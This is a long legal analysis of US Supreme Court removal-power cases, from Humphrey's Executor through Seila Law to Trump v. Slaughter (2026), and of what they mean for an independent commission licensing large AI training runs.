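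His main objection was that the director held great power alone and answered to nobody. He found only four earlier examples of a protected official running an agency alone, and called them "modern and contested" apart from one that lasted a single year during the Civil War. He added that some presidents would never get to appoint a director, and that the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve weakened a common means of presidential control, the annual budget.

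Roberts's complaint applies less strongly to a commission with staggered terms, but it becomes stronger as the terms get longer. An AI commission with its own funding and very long terms to slow a takeover would have been better protected in practice but easier to challenge in court.

*Seila Law* left *Humphrey's Executor* in place but read it narrowly. Roberts wrote that the decision's exception depended on the powers the Court had considered in 1935, even if the FTC had possessed others. On that reading, the exception protected a commission that mostly made reports and recommendations. The CFPB's director could issue binding rules, decide cases and seek heavy penalties in federal court, the last of which Roberts called "a quintessentially executive power". The modern FTC could do all of this too, so it was no longer clear that *Humphrey's Executor* protected even the FTC. The American Constitution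 Society's *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism* observes that the two exceptions are hard to reconcile with the majority's own principles. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch, thought so too, and was ready to repudiate what remained of the 1935 decision.

The Court also refused to uphold the bureau's structure by reading the listed causes for removal loosely. Paul Clement, whom the Court had invited to defend the director's protection, suggested that the causes might allow removal over general policy disagreements. Roberts replied that *Humphrey's Executor* had implicitly rejected that idea and that the statute's words did not support it. So where protection was valid, a president could not have treated an AI commissioner's vote against a training run as "neglect of duty" merely because the White House wanted the run to go ahead.

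*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the new rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency had a single director whom the president could remove only "for cause". Its defenders argued that it had less power over private businesses than the CFPB did. The Court still held the restriction invalid, saying that the breadth of an agency's authority does not decide the question because judges are poorly placed to rank agencies by importance. Giving an AI regulator a narrow remit would therefore not have been enough to make removal protection for a single director valid.

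*Collins* also limited what a challenger could gain. The agency's directors had held office lawfully, so their past decisions were not automatically void, and the shareholders who sued had to show that the removal restriction had harmed them. A developer might have proved that an AI commission's removal protection was unconstitutional without overturning the commission's refusal to allow its training run. The developer would have had a stronger claim if a court had blocked a president from replacing the commissioners who voted against it.

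### Justice Kagan's partial dissent

Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result in *Seila Law* on only one point, that the bureau should survive if its director lost protection. On the main question, she wrote for the four dissenters that the majority had invented both its rule and its exceptions. She argued that the Constitution does not mention dismissing officials at will and gives Congress broad power to design the executive branch, so Congress may protect officials as long as the president can still perform his constitutional duties. In her view, this was the test in *Morrison*, and it applied to principal and inferior officers alike. For-cause protection usually met it, because a president could still remove someone for incompetence or for breaking the law.

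She thought the distinction between one director and several commissioners made no sense even on the majority's terms, because a commission is at least as hard for the president to control as an individual, and possibly harder. That is a reasonable criticism of the majority's concern about accountability to the president, but it does not address Roberts's separate point that one protected official has no colleagues to persuade. That point matters for a compute veto because one director is easier to win over than a majority of commissioners.

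Kagan also argued that new problems often need new institutions and that judges know too little about administration to forbid them. She wrote that removal is only the most visible way to control an agency, and that appointments, procedure, internal organisation and personal relationships may matter as much. Roberts answered that presidential supervision was more necessary because government had grown into areas the framers could hardly have imagined. He also thought her test had no real limit.

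She did accept one limit, that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing close military or diplomatic advisers, because the president has his own constitutional duties in war and foreign affairs and needs people who will help him carry out his policy. This limit would matter a good deal for AI because a government's largest training runs may be military projects.

### A compute commission under the law of 2021

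The commission in the earlier example has five members with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and they can be removed only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2021, the best argument for its removal protection started from its close resemblance to the FTC of 1935. Its members would be experts from both parties who gained experience over overlapping terms, and they would spend most of their time judging applications against statutory standards. In *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court had expressly declined to revisit *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts, writing for himself and two other justices, had mentioned that Congress might try turning the CFPB into a multi-member agency. About two dozen commissions already had nearly identical removal clauses, and lower courts had to follow the 1935 decision until the Supreme Court overruled it.

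Congress could have strengthened this argument by keeping the commission's powers close to those of a tribunal. The commission would hold hearings and decide applications, while the Justice Department would bring any lawsuits and prosecutions. The commission would then lack the power to seek penalties in court, which Roberts had singled out as quintessentially executive. A defender could also have cited the word "substantial" in Roberts's description of the exception. *Seila Law* thus seemed to allow a commission to exercise a little executive power, although the 1935 Court had said that the FTC exercised none.

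The opposing case relied on the effect of a refusal. The FTC of 1935 had to ask a court to enforce its orders, whereas an AI commission's refusal would take effect at once, and a company that ignored it would be committing a crime. The commission would also decide by binding rule which companies needed permission. These powers are hard to describe as merely assisting Congress or the courts, and stopping a private company from training a model would count as substantial executive power on almost any reading of the term. Challengers could add that the Court had warned in *Seila Law* against using novel structures of government to address new technological problems, though licensing commissions were a much older form than a bureau with a single protected director.

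The commission's removal protection would have been harder to defend if its veto covered training runs by the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A president could argue that such a veto interfered with the command of the military, and Kagan's dissent might not have helped the commission. Congress could have avoided this objection by exempting government runs, but a president planning to seize power might well use a government run, so the exemption would remove the veto where it was most needed.

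Enforcement involved a similar trade-off. Relying on the Justice Department to bring cases would make the commission easier to defend in court but let the president control enforcement. With its own lawyers and the power to seek penalties, the commission would look more like the CFPB.

A drafter in 2021 could reasonably have expected the lower courts to uphold the commission, but the Supreme Court was much less likely to do so. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch had already said they would overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Brett Kavanaugh, as an appeals judge, had called independent agencies a threat to liberty. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the four dissenters in *Seila Law*, after that decision. The risk was clear well before the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

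The drafter also had to consider what would remain of the statute if a court struck down the removal protection. In both *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*, the Court removed the protection and kept the rest of the statute, because it thought Congress would have preferred an agency under the president's control to no agency. Roberts called this using "a scalpel rather than a bulldozer". That was probably right for consumer protection. But if a court did the same to an AI commission, companies would still need a licence for every large training run, and the president could dismiss commissioners for how they voted. Congress could have tried to prevent this by making the licensing power lapse if the protection was struck down, but then large training runs would need no licence.

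## What did the dismissals of 2025 and Trump v. Slaughter change?

In 2025 Donald Trump began the challenge to removal protections that a drafter in 2021 had reason to fear. According to the Congressional Research Service, he has dismissed dozens of officials whose statutes allowed removal only for cause since his second term began. In most cases his administration did not try to show cause and argued instead that the restrictions were unconstitutional. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

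### The dismissals and the interim orders

Two of the early lawsuits concerned Gwynne Wilcox, whose dismissal had left the NLRB without a quorum, and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board. District judges reinstated both, citing *Humphrey's Executor*. The government appealed and asked for a stay, which would suspend those orders during the appeal. On 28 March 2025, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, granted the stay by two votes to one (Michigan Public, *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies*, 2025). Ten days later the full D.C. Circuit put both women back in office because its judges thought they had to follow the 1935 precedent until the Supreme Court overturned it (Roll Call, *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired*, 2025).

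In May the Supreme Court granted the stay, which removed Wilcox and Harris from office again. The justices left *Humphrey's Executor* in place for the time being, but they thought the government would probably win because the NLRB exercised "considerable executive power". In July they let Trump remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka. The three had argued that he could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Reinstated Democratic NCUA Board Members Fired by Trump Return to Work* (2025).

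The same month, a district judge reinstated Todd Harper and Tanya Otsuka to the board of the National Credit Union Administration. Their dismissal in April had left the board with one member. Within days, an appeals court sidelined them both again, Banking Dive reports.

The case that ended *Humphrey's Executor* came from the FTC, as *Humphrey's Executor* itself had. The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office. He named a new chair, and the old one, Lina Khan, resigned, which left two members from each party. In March 2025, while his nominee for Khan's seat was awaiting Senate confirmation, he dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is close to what Roosevelt had told Humphrey. Bedoya later resigned, so only Slaughter's claim went forward.

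A district judge ruled for Slaughter. On 2 September the D.C. Circuit refused a stay because the Supreme Court had decided the same question about the same agency ninety years earlier, in *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court granted the stay anyway and took the case before the appeals court could rule on it. In December, days before the justices heard the arguments, D.C. Circuit judges Gregory Katsas and Justin Walker ruled against Wilcox and Harris. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* explains that they thought *Seila Law* had already narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* enough for them to rule this way without waiting for the Supreme Court to overturn it.

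Slaughter waited fifteen months for a final ruling, and interim orders kept most of the dismissed commissioners out of office while their cases continued. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, was an exception because the courts let her stay. An AI commissioner with a sound legal claim could also have been kept out of office during the litigation.

### What the Court held

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers. He reasoned that officers who carry out the laws use the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The majority and the dissent disagreed sharply about whether founding-era history supports this.

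Roberts identified three powers that made the FTC executive:

- It makes binding rules. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" practices, for example, and left the commission to define them.
- It investigates businesses and decides cases against them in-house. A company may have to obey the commission's order, on pain of financial penalties, before any court has looked at it.
- It sues in federal court on behalf of the United States and chooses which remedies to seek. One of its suits produced a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025.

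He did not say how many of these an agency needs before the president may dismiss its members at will, but one is probably enough. He said all that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was the observation that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the president's removal power. The Court overruled anything else that was left. In 2021 a defender of an AI commission could still have argued that its executive power was not "substantial", but that argument is no longer available.

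Slaughter's lawyers had proposed a looser test, under which courts would accept removal protection whenever Congress had reasonable grounds for it. Roberts rejected this because it would let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and most of the Department of Justice. The best argument for protecting commissioners who hold a compute veto relies on the same kind of grounds, since it holds that a president who controlled AI training could use it to seize power. Under *Slaughter*, a court considers only whether the commissioners exercise executive power, not whether presidential control would be dangerous.

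The majority left several matters open. It declined to define the limits of executive power, since the FTC fell well within them. It accepted that some functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch might be exempt, and gave the Federal Reserve as an example. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection. The majority also left open the status of judges on the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, who serve fixed terms, unlike ordinary federal judges, who hold office for life under Article III of the Constitution. Justice Clarence Thomas refused to join the part of the opinion containing these reservations, so that part had five votes. The majority did not directly address whether Congress may still protect inferior officers, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as another open question.

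### A compute commission's powers, one by one

The table compares the functions of a compute commission with the powers that Roberts discussed. The last column gives an estimate of whether Congress could still protect members who perform each function from at-will dismissal.

| Function | Closest FTC power | Protection still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting or changing the compute threshold | Binding rules | No |
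| Granting or refusing a licence | In-house decisions | Very unlikely |
| Inspecting data centres to enforce licences | Investigations | Very unlikely |
| Fining a company | In-house orders backed by penalties | No |
| Suing a company | Suits for the United States | No |

Raising the threshold would be binding rulemaking, because it would change which companies need permission. Congress could avoid giving the commission this power by writing the threshold and a formula for raising it each year into the statute. But the members would still lose removal protection if they kept any other executive function.

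The FTC does not license anyone to do business, so Roberts had no need to discuss licensing, but his general test covers it. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A commission that told a company it could not start a training run would be applying an act of Congress to that company, and its refusal would take effect without a court order.

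An AI commission might also have to go to court to fine a company. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority and also wrote separately, pointed out that the Court has begun to question whether agencies may decide such cases themselves. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that people whom the SEC accused of fraud had a right to a jury when the agency sought financial penalties. But Roberts placed the power to sue at the very core of executive authority and wrote that Congress may not separate it from the executive branch. After *Slaughter*, giving the commission its own lawyers no longer keeps enforcement outside the president's control, because the president can dismiss the commissioners who instruct them.

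A commission without a removal clause, such as ControlAI's panel, is no better off, because nobody can now safely assume that the law protects its members. Gorsuch noted that SEC commissioners, who also lack a removal clause, had generally kept their independence because everyone assumed the law protected them.

### A bare power to refuse

Congress might try to avoid the ruling by giving the commission much less to do. The statute itself could set the threshold and the safety criteria, and the Justice Department could handle inspections, fines and lawsuits. The commissioners would only hear evidence on the applications they received and approve or deny them.

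Such a body would look much like a court. Its defenders could cite *Wiener v. United States*, the 1958 case that protected a member of the War Claims Commission from removal. Roberts described that commission as "solely adjudicatory" and did not say whether the decision still stands. They could also point out that he left open whether Tax Court judges, who likewise apply a statute to the cases people bring to them, can be protected from removal.

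The fate of the Merit Systems Protection Board suggests that this would not work. In a brief supporting Harris, which Senator Van Hollen's office published with *Van Hollen, Colleagues File Amicus Brief Urging Reinstatement*, a group of senators argued that the board "waits passively" for appeals and applies the law to the facts, unlike agencies that make rules and bring prosecutions. They complained that the D.C. Circuit's majority had classified the board's powers as executive anyway. *Wiener* is also weak support, because the Court relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to decide it.

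An AI commission would have a weaker case than either of those bodies. The war claims commission compensated people for past injuries, and the merit board judges whether the government treated its own employees lawfully. A licensing commission would have to predict whether a model that does not yet exist will be dangerous and, if so, forbid a private company to build it. Congress could make the work more judicial by setting exact criteria, such as a list of tests that the developer's plan must include. But the more exact the criteria, the less power the members would have to reject a plan that met them all and would still give a president exclusive access to a dangerous system.

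The resemblance to a court would help even less if the veto covered the government's own training runs. Roberts began his history with the state governments of the 1770s and 1780s, when most governors needed a council's consent to act. He presented the single presidency as a deliberate rejection of that model. A president who needed permission from five protected commissioners to train a military model would be in much the same position as those governors.

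### Advisers and investigators

Removal protection looks much safer for a body that has no power to stop anything. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission, in which the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. Congress could therefore probably give fixed terms and removal protection to a panel of engineers that studies planned training runs, publishes its findings, and advises Congress on where to set the threshold.

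It is less clear how far such a panel could go in gathering information. Elsewhere in the opinion, while criticising the reasoning of 1935, Roberts described "investigative and prosecutorial" powers as quintessentially executive. The two passages are compatible if an investigation's purpose determines which kind of power it is, so that visiting a data centre to prepare a report for Congress is legislative and visiting it to catch a company breaking its licence is executive. But a court might also consider whether the company could refuse to let inspectors in. A panel that relied on cooperation, or on Congress's own power to demand documents, would be legally safer than one that could punish a refusal.

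Congress also could not turn the panel's advice into a veto by requiring the advisers to certify a run as safe before it begins. The advisers would then decide whether the company could proceed, whatever the statute called their decision. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Comptroller General's work similarly took the form of a report, but the president had to order the spending cuts it specified, and the Court treated the task as executive.

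Like dissenting commissioners, the panel could still warn Congress about a secret plan, but stopping the run would then be up to someone else.

### Who would inherit the veto

If a court strikes down the commissioners' protection from removal, it must also decide what happens to their powers, a question of severability that *Slaughter* did not settle. The dissent argued that Congress created these agencies expecting them to be independent. In footnote 3, Roberts replied that such evidence is relevant only to severability. The Court's usual practice, he wrote, is to strike out the removal clause and leave the rest of the statute intact. He added that if the dissenters now believed Congress would have preferred "no [agency] at all" to one whose members the president can dismiss, they were free to say so in a case that raised the point.

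The footnote leaves room for argument, but recent practice favours keeping the agency. In *Seila Law* (2020), seven justices voted to preserve the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without its director's protection from removal, and five of them still sit on the Court. After *Slaughter*, the FTC kept its authority under some 80 statutes, but the president could dismiss its commissioners at will. It had two on the day of the ruling, both Republicans.

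If commissioners lost their protection from removal, a compute veto that Congress created to restrain the president would be worse than no statute, because the president could control it. Without a licensing law, a president who wanted to stop a rival's training run would have to find some other legal power to do so. With one, the president could dismiss commissioners until those who remained would refuse the rival and approve a favoured developer, limited only by the quorum requirement and the Senate.

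A defender of the original bargain could answer that an AI commission differs from earlier agencies. It is easy to suppose that Congress would have wanted to keep a consumer bureau even under presidential control, because consumers may be better off with one than with none. That would be much harder to suppose of an AI commission if Congress had created it mainly because it did not trust any president with the veto. But the statute would probably have other purposes too, such as preventing accidents, and a judge would be reluctant to end all licensing of dangerous training runs to honour one of them. Unless the statute specified what should happen if the president gained control, the outcome would depend on which purpose the judge thought most important.

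The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that *Slaughter* did not settle what happens to existing rules, consent decrees and enforcement orders, and expects companies to challenge some of them. An AI developer whose application a commission had turned down would also have an incentive to challenge that decision.

### Gorsuch's warning and the dissent's predictions

Gorsuch agreed that the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners, but he worried about the other powers the president would gain. Over the decades Congress had let independent agencies write rules that carry criminal penalties and judge disputes under them, perhaps because it believed no president could control them. Agencies can still judge disputes in-house, he wrote, but the White House now controls that power.

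He was thinking of the agencies' combined effect. A business that has fallen out of favour might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, but it might not also survive an FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices and a prosecution for a new crime that the SEC had defined. An AI company that supported the opposition would face the same agencies, plus one that could forbid it to train its next model.

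Gorsuch also doubted that Congress could take such powers back. Congress can delegate a power by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it will veto any bill to remove it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. This is a reason for caution before creating a compute veto. If the courts later struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, Congress would need a supermajority to repeal the law over the president's veto.

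His remedy was for the courts to limit what Congress may delegate, by requiring Congress to make the important decisions itself and define offences clearly. No other justice joined his opinion. If the Court moved in that direction, a statute that told the commission to refuse any "unacceptably dangerous" training run would be vulnerable, and Congress would have to spell out the criteria. A president who controlled the commission would then have less room to favour one developer over another.

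Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, predicted that dozens of commissions would become ordinary executive agencies. Her list included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from which the president had already dismissed Christopher Hanson in 2025. She expected other safeguards to fail along with removal protection. A president can evade a party-balance rule by dismissing every member of the other party, and can end a long fixed term at any time. Enough dismissals would reduce a commission to its chair, as had happened at the National Credit Union Administration more than a year earlier.

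Sotomayor also thought the majority's reasoning would spread beyond commissioners. Roberts had quoted James Madison's image of a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president. If that chain must be unbroken, she feared, inferior officers and perhaps ordinary civil servants could lose their protection too. She asked how a court could tell a protected tribunal from an unprotected agency when, in the majority's view, both exercise executive power. She also could not see why an exception based on history should cover only bodies that influence monetary policy. She predicted "chaos" in the lower courts.

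### The cases since June 2026

The first disputes after the ruling bear out her prediction that these questions would end up in court. Harper and Otsuka's case over the National Credit Union Administration had been on hold for nearly a year while the justices considered *Slaughter*. Banking Dive reported in July 2026 that they were still arguing that their agency resembles the Federal Reserve. Their agency is at least a financial regulator, which helps the comparison with a central bank. If a court accepted the comparison, it would have to explain how close the resemblance must be, and that would help anyone trying to design an agency exempt from the ruling.

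The bigger test concerns inferior officers. Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch were assistant chief immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, not the courts. They appealed their dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the body from which Trump had removed Harris. On 20 March 2026 the board accepted the administration's argument that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The board relied on the two judges' authority over cases and policy. An article in Lawfare objects that the Supreme Court has consistently let Congress protect inferior officers from removal.

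In June the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to hear the case. In a brief included in *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, from Senator Van Hollen's office, members of Congress argue that *Slaughter* concerned principal officers and does not control the outcome. They add that the board's reasoning could strip countless other career employees of protection. On 14 September, before the court had heard the case, Candela (2026) called it perhaps the most important for federal employees since 1883, in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*. Another dismissed immigration judge has won the right to continue a challenge in a lower court, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*.

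These cases matter for an AI commission because its chief inspector would also be an inferior officer. Before *Slaughter*, Congress could not safely protect the inspector from removal if it also protected the commissioners, because the Court had rejected two layers of protection in 2010. Now that the president can dismiss the commissioners at will, protecting the inspector would create only one layer. If Jackler and Jaroch win, Congress might be able to protect the inspector even though it can no longer protect the commissioners. That protection would be legally safest for an inspector who only gathered facts. An inspector who could halt a training run would be much more like the two judges, whom the board let the government dismiss because of their authority.

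## Does the case for full presidential control succeed?

The majority in *Slaughter* relied on unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Applied to a compute veto, the theory has four premises:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to one president.
2. Executive power includes the power to dismiss the officers who help to exercise it.
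3. Congress cannot limit the power of dismissal.
4. Enforcing a statute against private parties is an exercise of executive power.

If all four hold, a president may dismiss at will any commissioner who can refuse a company permission to train a model. Lower courts must now accept that conclusion for agencies like the FTC. Whether the argument is sound still matters, because the Supreme Court has yet to decide whether it also covers other officials, such as inspectors. It also matters to anyone who would amend the Constitution or design another country's regulator.

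### A single president

Few people dispute the first premise. On 4 June 1787 the Constitutional Convention chose a single executive by a vote of seven states to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* (2026) recounts. Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who wanted three executives, called a single one the "foetus of monarchy". James Wilson of Pennsylvania thought three executives would never stop fighting one another.

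Scholars disagree about what "the executive Power" includes. Some read it as everything the British king could do, apart from the powers that the Constitution gave to someone else, while others read it as only the power to carry out laws that others have made. The record of the Convention favours the narrower reading. Wilson, a leading advocate of a single president, said the king's prerogatives were not a proper guide, and no delegate argued for copying them. Nelson (2025), in *Must Administrative Officers Serve at the President's Pleasure?*, relies on research by Julian Davis Mortenson, who distinguishes executive power from the royal prerogative. If Mortenson is right, the president would not have inherited a power of dismissal even if the king had one. Wurman (2020), however, counts four plausible readings of the clause, two of them versions of the narrower one.

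One can accept the first premise and reject the second. *The Unitary Executive Without Inherent Presidential Removal Power* (Harrison, 2023) argues that the president controls all executive activity, including any discretion that a statute gives to officials, but has no constitutional right to a particular means of control. On this view, Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal as long as it gave the president some other effective tool, such as a power to overrule their votes. That protection would not make a compute veto independent of the president. A president who could not dismiss the commissioners but could order them to license a training run would still hold the veto, so critics of the theory have to refute more than the claim about removal.

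### Dismissal as an executive power

The leading academic defence of the second premise is *The Executive Power of Removal*, by the law professors Bamzai and Prakash (2023). They argue that in the founding era "executive power" included authority to remove executive officials at will, and that early presidents used this authority, dismissing officers and issuing commissions that lasted only as long as the president wished. In a reply to critics, *How to Think About the Removal Power*, Bamzai and Prakash (2024) claim that the president has this power at least over officers whom the president appoints.

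Wurman's (2025) brief in *Slaughter* makes an argument that does not depend on the king's powers. It starts from the narrow reading, on which the president sees that other people carry out the laws. The brief argues that he must be able to appoint those people to do this, and that the power to appoint includes the power to remove. Thomas Jefferson had already written in 1780 that "he who appoints may remove". This is probably the best version of the argument for full presidential control, because it survives Mortenson's objection.

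But the Senate must consent to the president's appointments of senior officers, so the same reasoning could give the Senate a share in dismissals. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* No. 77, one of the essays urging the states to ratify the Constitution, that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Chief Justice John Roberts replied in the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion that scholars still debate whether "displace" meant "remove" or "replace".

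British practice was also less uniform than the theory requires. William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, which many Americans read at the time, described the king's powers at length without listing a general power to remove officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the offices he described were held at the king's pleasure and others for life. In 1701 Parliament protected judges from dismissal, although they were then the king's officers.

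Nelson also argues from the text of Article II, which allows the president to demand written opinions from the heads of departments. The framers would have had little reason to spell out so minor a power if they thought they had already given the president full command over these officials.

None of this rules out a presidential power to dismiss officials. Rebecca Slaughter's lawyers accepted that the Constitution gives the president a "default" removal power, which applies unless Congress provides otherwise. But the theory requires a power that Congress cannot change, and its main historical evidence for that comes from the summer of 1789.

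### What the House voted on in 1789

In June 1789 the House of Representatives debated a bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs, under a secretary "to be removable by the President". Historians sort the members into four loose factions:

- The presidential faction believed that the Constitution itself gave the president the power of removal.
- The congressional faction believed that Congress could decide who might remove an officer and on what terms.
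- The senatorial faction believed that the Senate had to consent.
- The impeachment faction believed that impeachment was the only way to remove anyone.

The first two factions joined to approve the words about removal, by 33 or 34 votes to 20. Both could support the wording because one faction thought it described a power the president already had and the other thought it granted that power.

On 22 June Egbert Benson of New York, working with James Madison, proposed that the House delete "to be removable by the President" and add a clause about who should keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary. The House voted to add the clause, then to delete the original words, and finally to pass the bill, with a different majority each time. The Senate then split 10–10, and Vice President John Adams broke the tie in the bill's favour.

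Roberts, like Taft in *Myers*, read this as deciding that the Constitution gives the president the power of removal. Benson had explained that the original words might seem to confer the power, whereas the new clause would assume that the president already had it. Madison wrote to Jefferson afterwards that Congress had taken this view. Roberts also cited Richard Bland Lee, who later wrote that the House had decided against Congress's authority. Lee's account is better evidence than Madison's because Lee had argued for that authority in the debate and had no reason to exaggerate his defeat.

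Sceptics answer that no majority ever supported the theory. A simplified example shows how the presidential faction could win every vote even though most members did not share its view. Suppose a house of 50 members has 18 in the presidential faction, 14 in the congressional faction, and 18 who favour Senate consent or impeachment. The first two groups add the clause about the papers by 32 votes to 18. The presidential faction then deletes the original words by 36 votes to 14, with the help of the 18 members who never wanted them. Finally, the first two groups pass the bill by 32 votes to 18.

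The actual votes are consistent with this account but do not prove it. A member who voted to keep the original words may still have believed in the presidential theory, since Madison had first defended those words as an explanation of what the Constitution meant.

Shugerman (2023), in *The Indecisions of 1789*, therefore looks at why Madison changed the wording and concludes that he was deliberately ambiguous. Senator William Maclay's diary recorded opposition in the Senate in the days before 22 June, so Shugerman sees the new clause as an attempt to get the bill through. Opponents called the change a retreat, while Madison's side presented it as a victory. The First Congress often wrote explicit explanatory clauses when it wanted to declare what something meant, but it did not here. That is strong evidence against treating a clause about office papers as a considered ruling on the Constitution.

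Madison and Hamilton, the theory's two most quoted authorities, also changed their minds. According to the Congressional Research Service, Madison first said that Congress could set the terms on which officers served, and later that Congress had no power over removal. Hamilton abandoned the view he had published in *The Federalist* and told Benson so during the debate. Representative William Smith, who had just quoted the essay in a speech, wrote in a letter that Hamilton was now a candidate for secretary of finance.

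Even on the majority's account, the House was choosing between removal by the president alone and removal with the Senate's consent. Nobody proposed a list of permitted causes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, quoted a 2006 article in which Prakash himself concluded that the Decision of 1789 did not deny Congress authority to modify the removal power. Roberts replied that whether the Constitution gives the president this power and whether Congress may modify it are the same question, because Congress cannot reduce any power that comes from the Constitution.

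### Whether Congress may set limits

Roberts compared the power to remove officials to the president's powers to pardon offenders and veto bills. Congress could not pass a law allowing pardons only for good cause, so he argued that it cannot limit dismissals that way either. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Constitution names the pardon and the veto, whereas the removal power is inferred from the president's need for obedient subordinates. Congress's authority to pass "necessary and proper" laws lets it decide whether to grant a power that is merely useful for carrying out another. Senator John C. Calhoun made this argument in 1835, and Nelson makes it now. Nelson adds that a president might also find it helpful to imprison disobedient officials, though nobody thinks the Constitution allows it.

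Nelson is an originalist, meaning he interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, and he once clerked for Justice Clarence Thomas. His essay appeared while *Slaughter* was before the Court, and Slaughter's lawyers used its wording almost unchanged in the reasonableness test that Roberts rejected. Hamburger (2025) replied in *Removal* within two months because he thought Nelson might sway the justices.

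Roberts's best reply to this position is that it has no obvious limit. If Congress can restrict the grounds for dismissal, he asked, why must it give the president any say at all? The worry is fair, because Nelson is open to the idea that the president could remove some officers only by persuading Congress to impeach them. Nelson does accept that Congress cannot give the Senate a veto over dismissals, so he thinks *Myers* reached the right result for the wrong reason.

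Early statutes offer some evidence that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss officials. The scholars Manners and Menand argue that at the founding a fixed term of office normally prevented dismissal before the term ended. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court cited an 1820 law that gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure. The "but" suggests that the term alone would have protected them. Roberts cited Madison's plan for a comptroller of the Treasury, who would serve a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President", as evidence that a fixed term was compatible with dismissal at will. But if Manners and Menand are right, Madison needed that exception to let the president remove the comptroller early, so the plan supports their view at least as well.

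The Sinking Fund Commission is the early body most like a modern commission. Congress created it in 1790 to stabilise the national debt. Its five members were the vice president, the chief justice and three cabinet secretaries. The president could not dismiss the vice president or the chief justice from their main offices. Roberts, citing Bamzai and Prakash, thought the president could still have removed them from the commission. Sotomayor answered that there is no evidence that any president did so, and that the president could not have named a new vice president or chief justice to take the empty seat.

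The example gives neither side much support. The president could dismiss the three secretaries at any time, and three votes out of five were enough to control the commission. A compute commission built the same way would have two independent members who could observe its decisions but not outvote the other three. Still, the Sinking Fund counts against the strictest form of the theory, on which nobody outside the president's control may take any part in executive decisions. That objection fails only if the president could have expelled the chief justice from the commission, which no president tried to do.

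### Licensing as executive work

The fourth premise is much sounder than the third. Nelson accepts it even though he rejects the theory as a whole. Only Congress can exercise legislative power, and only true federal courts can exercise the judicial power described in Article III, so whatever else the federal government does must be executive. A decision to license a training run is clearly executive in this sense.

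Sotomayor defended the older term "quasi-judicial", which lawyers used long before 1935 for officials whose work resembled a judge's. Madison described the comptroller's duties in similar terms and thought there might be strong reasons not to let the executive dismiss such an officer at will. Resemblance to a judge's work is a good reason for Congress to protect some executive officers from dismissal, but it does not show that their work is not executive, so this is another objection to the third premise.

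Nelson thinks the third premise is more dangerous because the category is so broad. If nearly everything the government does each day is executive, and the president may dismiss anyone who does it, the president has more power than the founding generation could have foreseen.

The third premise is the weakest of the four. The historical evidence supports the view that the president could dismiss officers when no statute prevented it, but it is too divided to show that Congress could never impose limits. That weakness does not change the law, which *Slaughter* settled for agencies like the FTC and almost certainly for a compute commission too. But the Court decided only what the Constitution requires, and at-will removal could be required and still be a bad way to run an AI regulator.

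### Who answers for the commission's decisions?

The practical case for presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Suppose the commission approves a training run that ends in disaster. If the president could not dismiss the members, he can truthfully say that the decision was not his, and voters have nobody to punish. If he could have dismissed them, he shares the blame. Hamilton similarly objected that a plural executive tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

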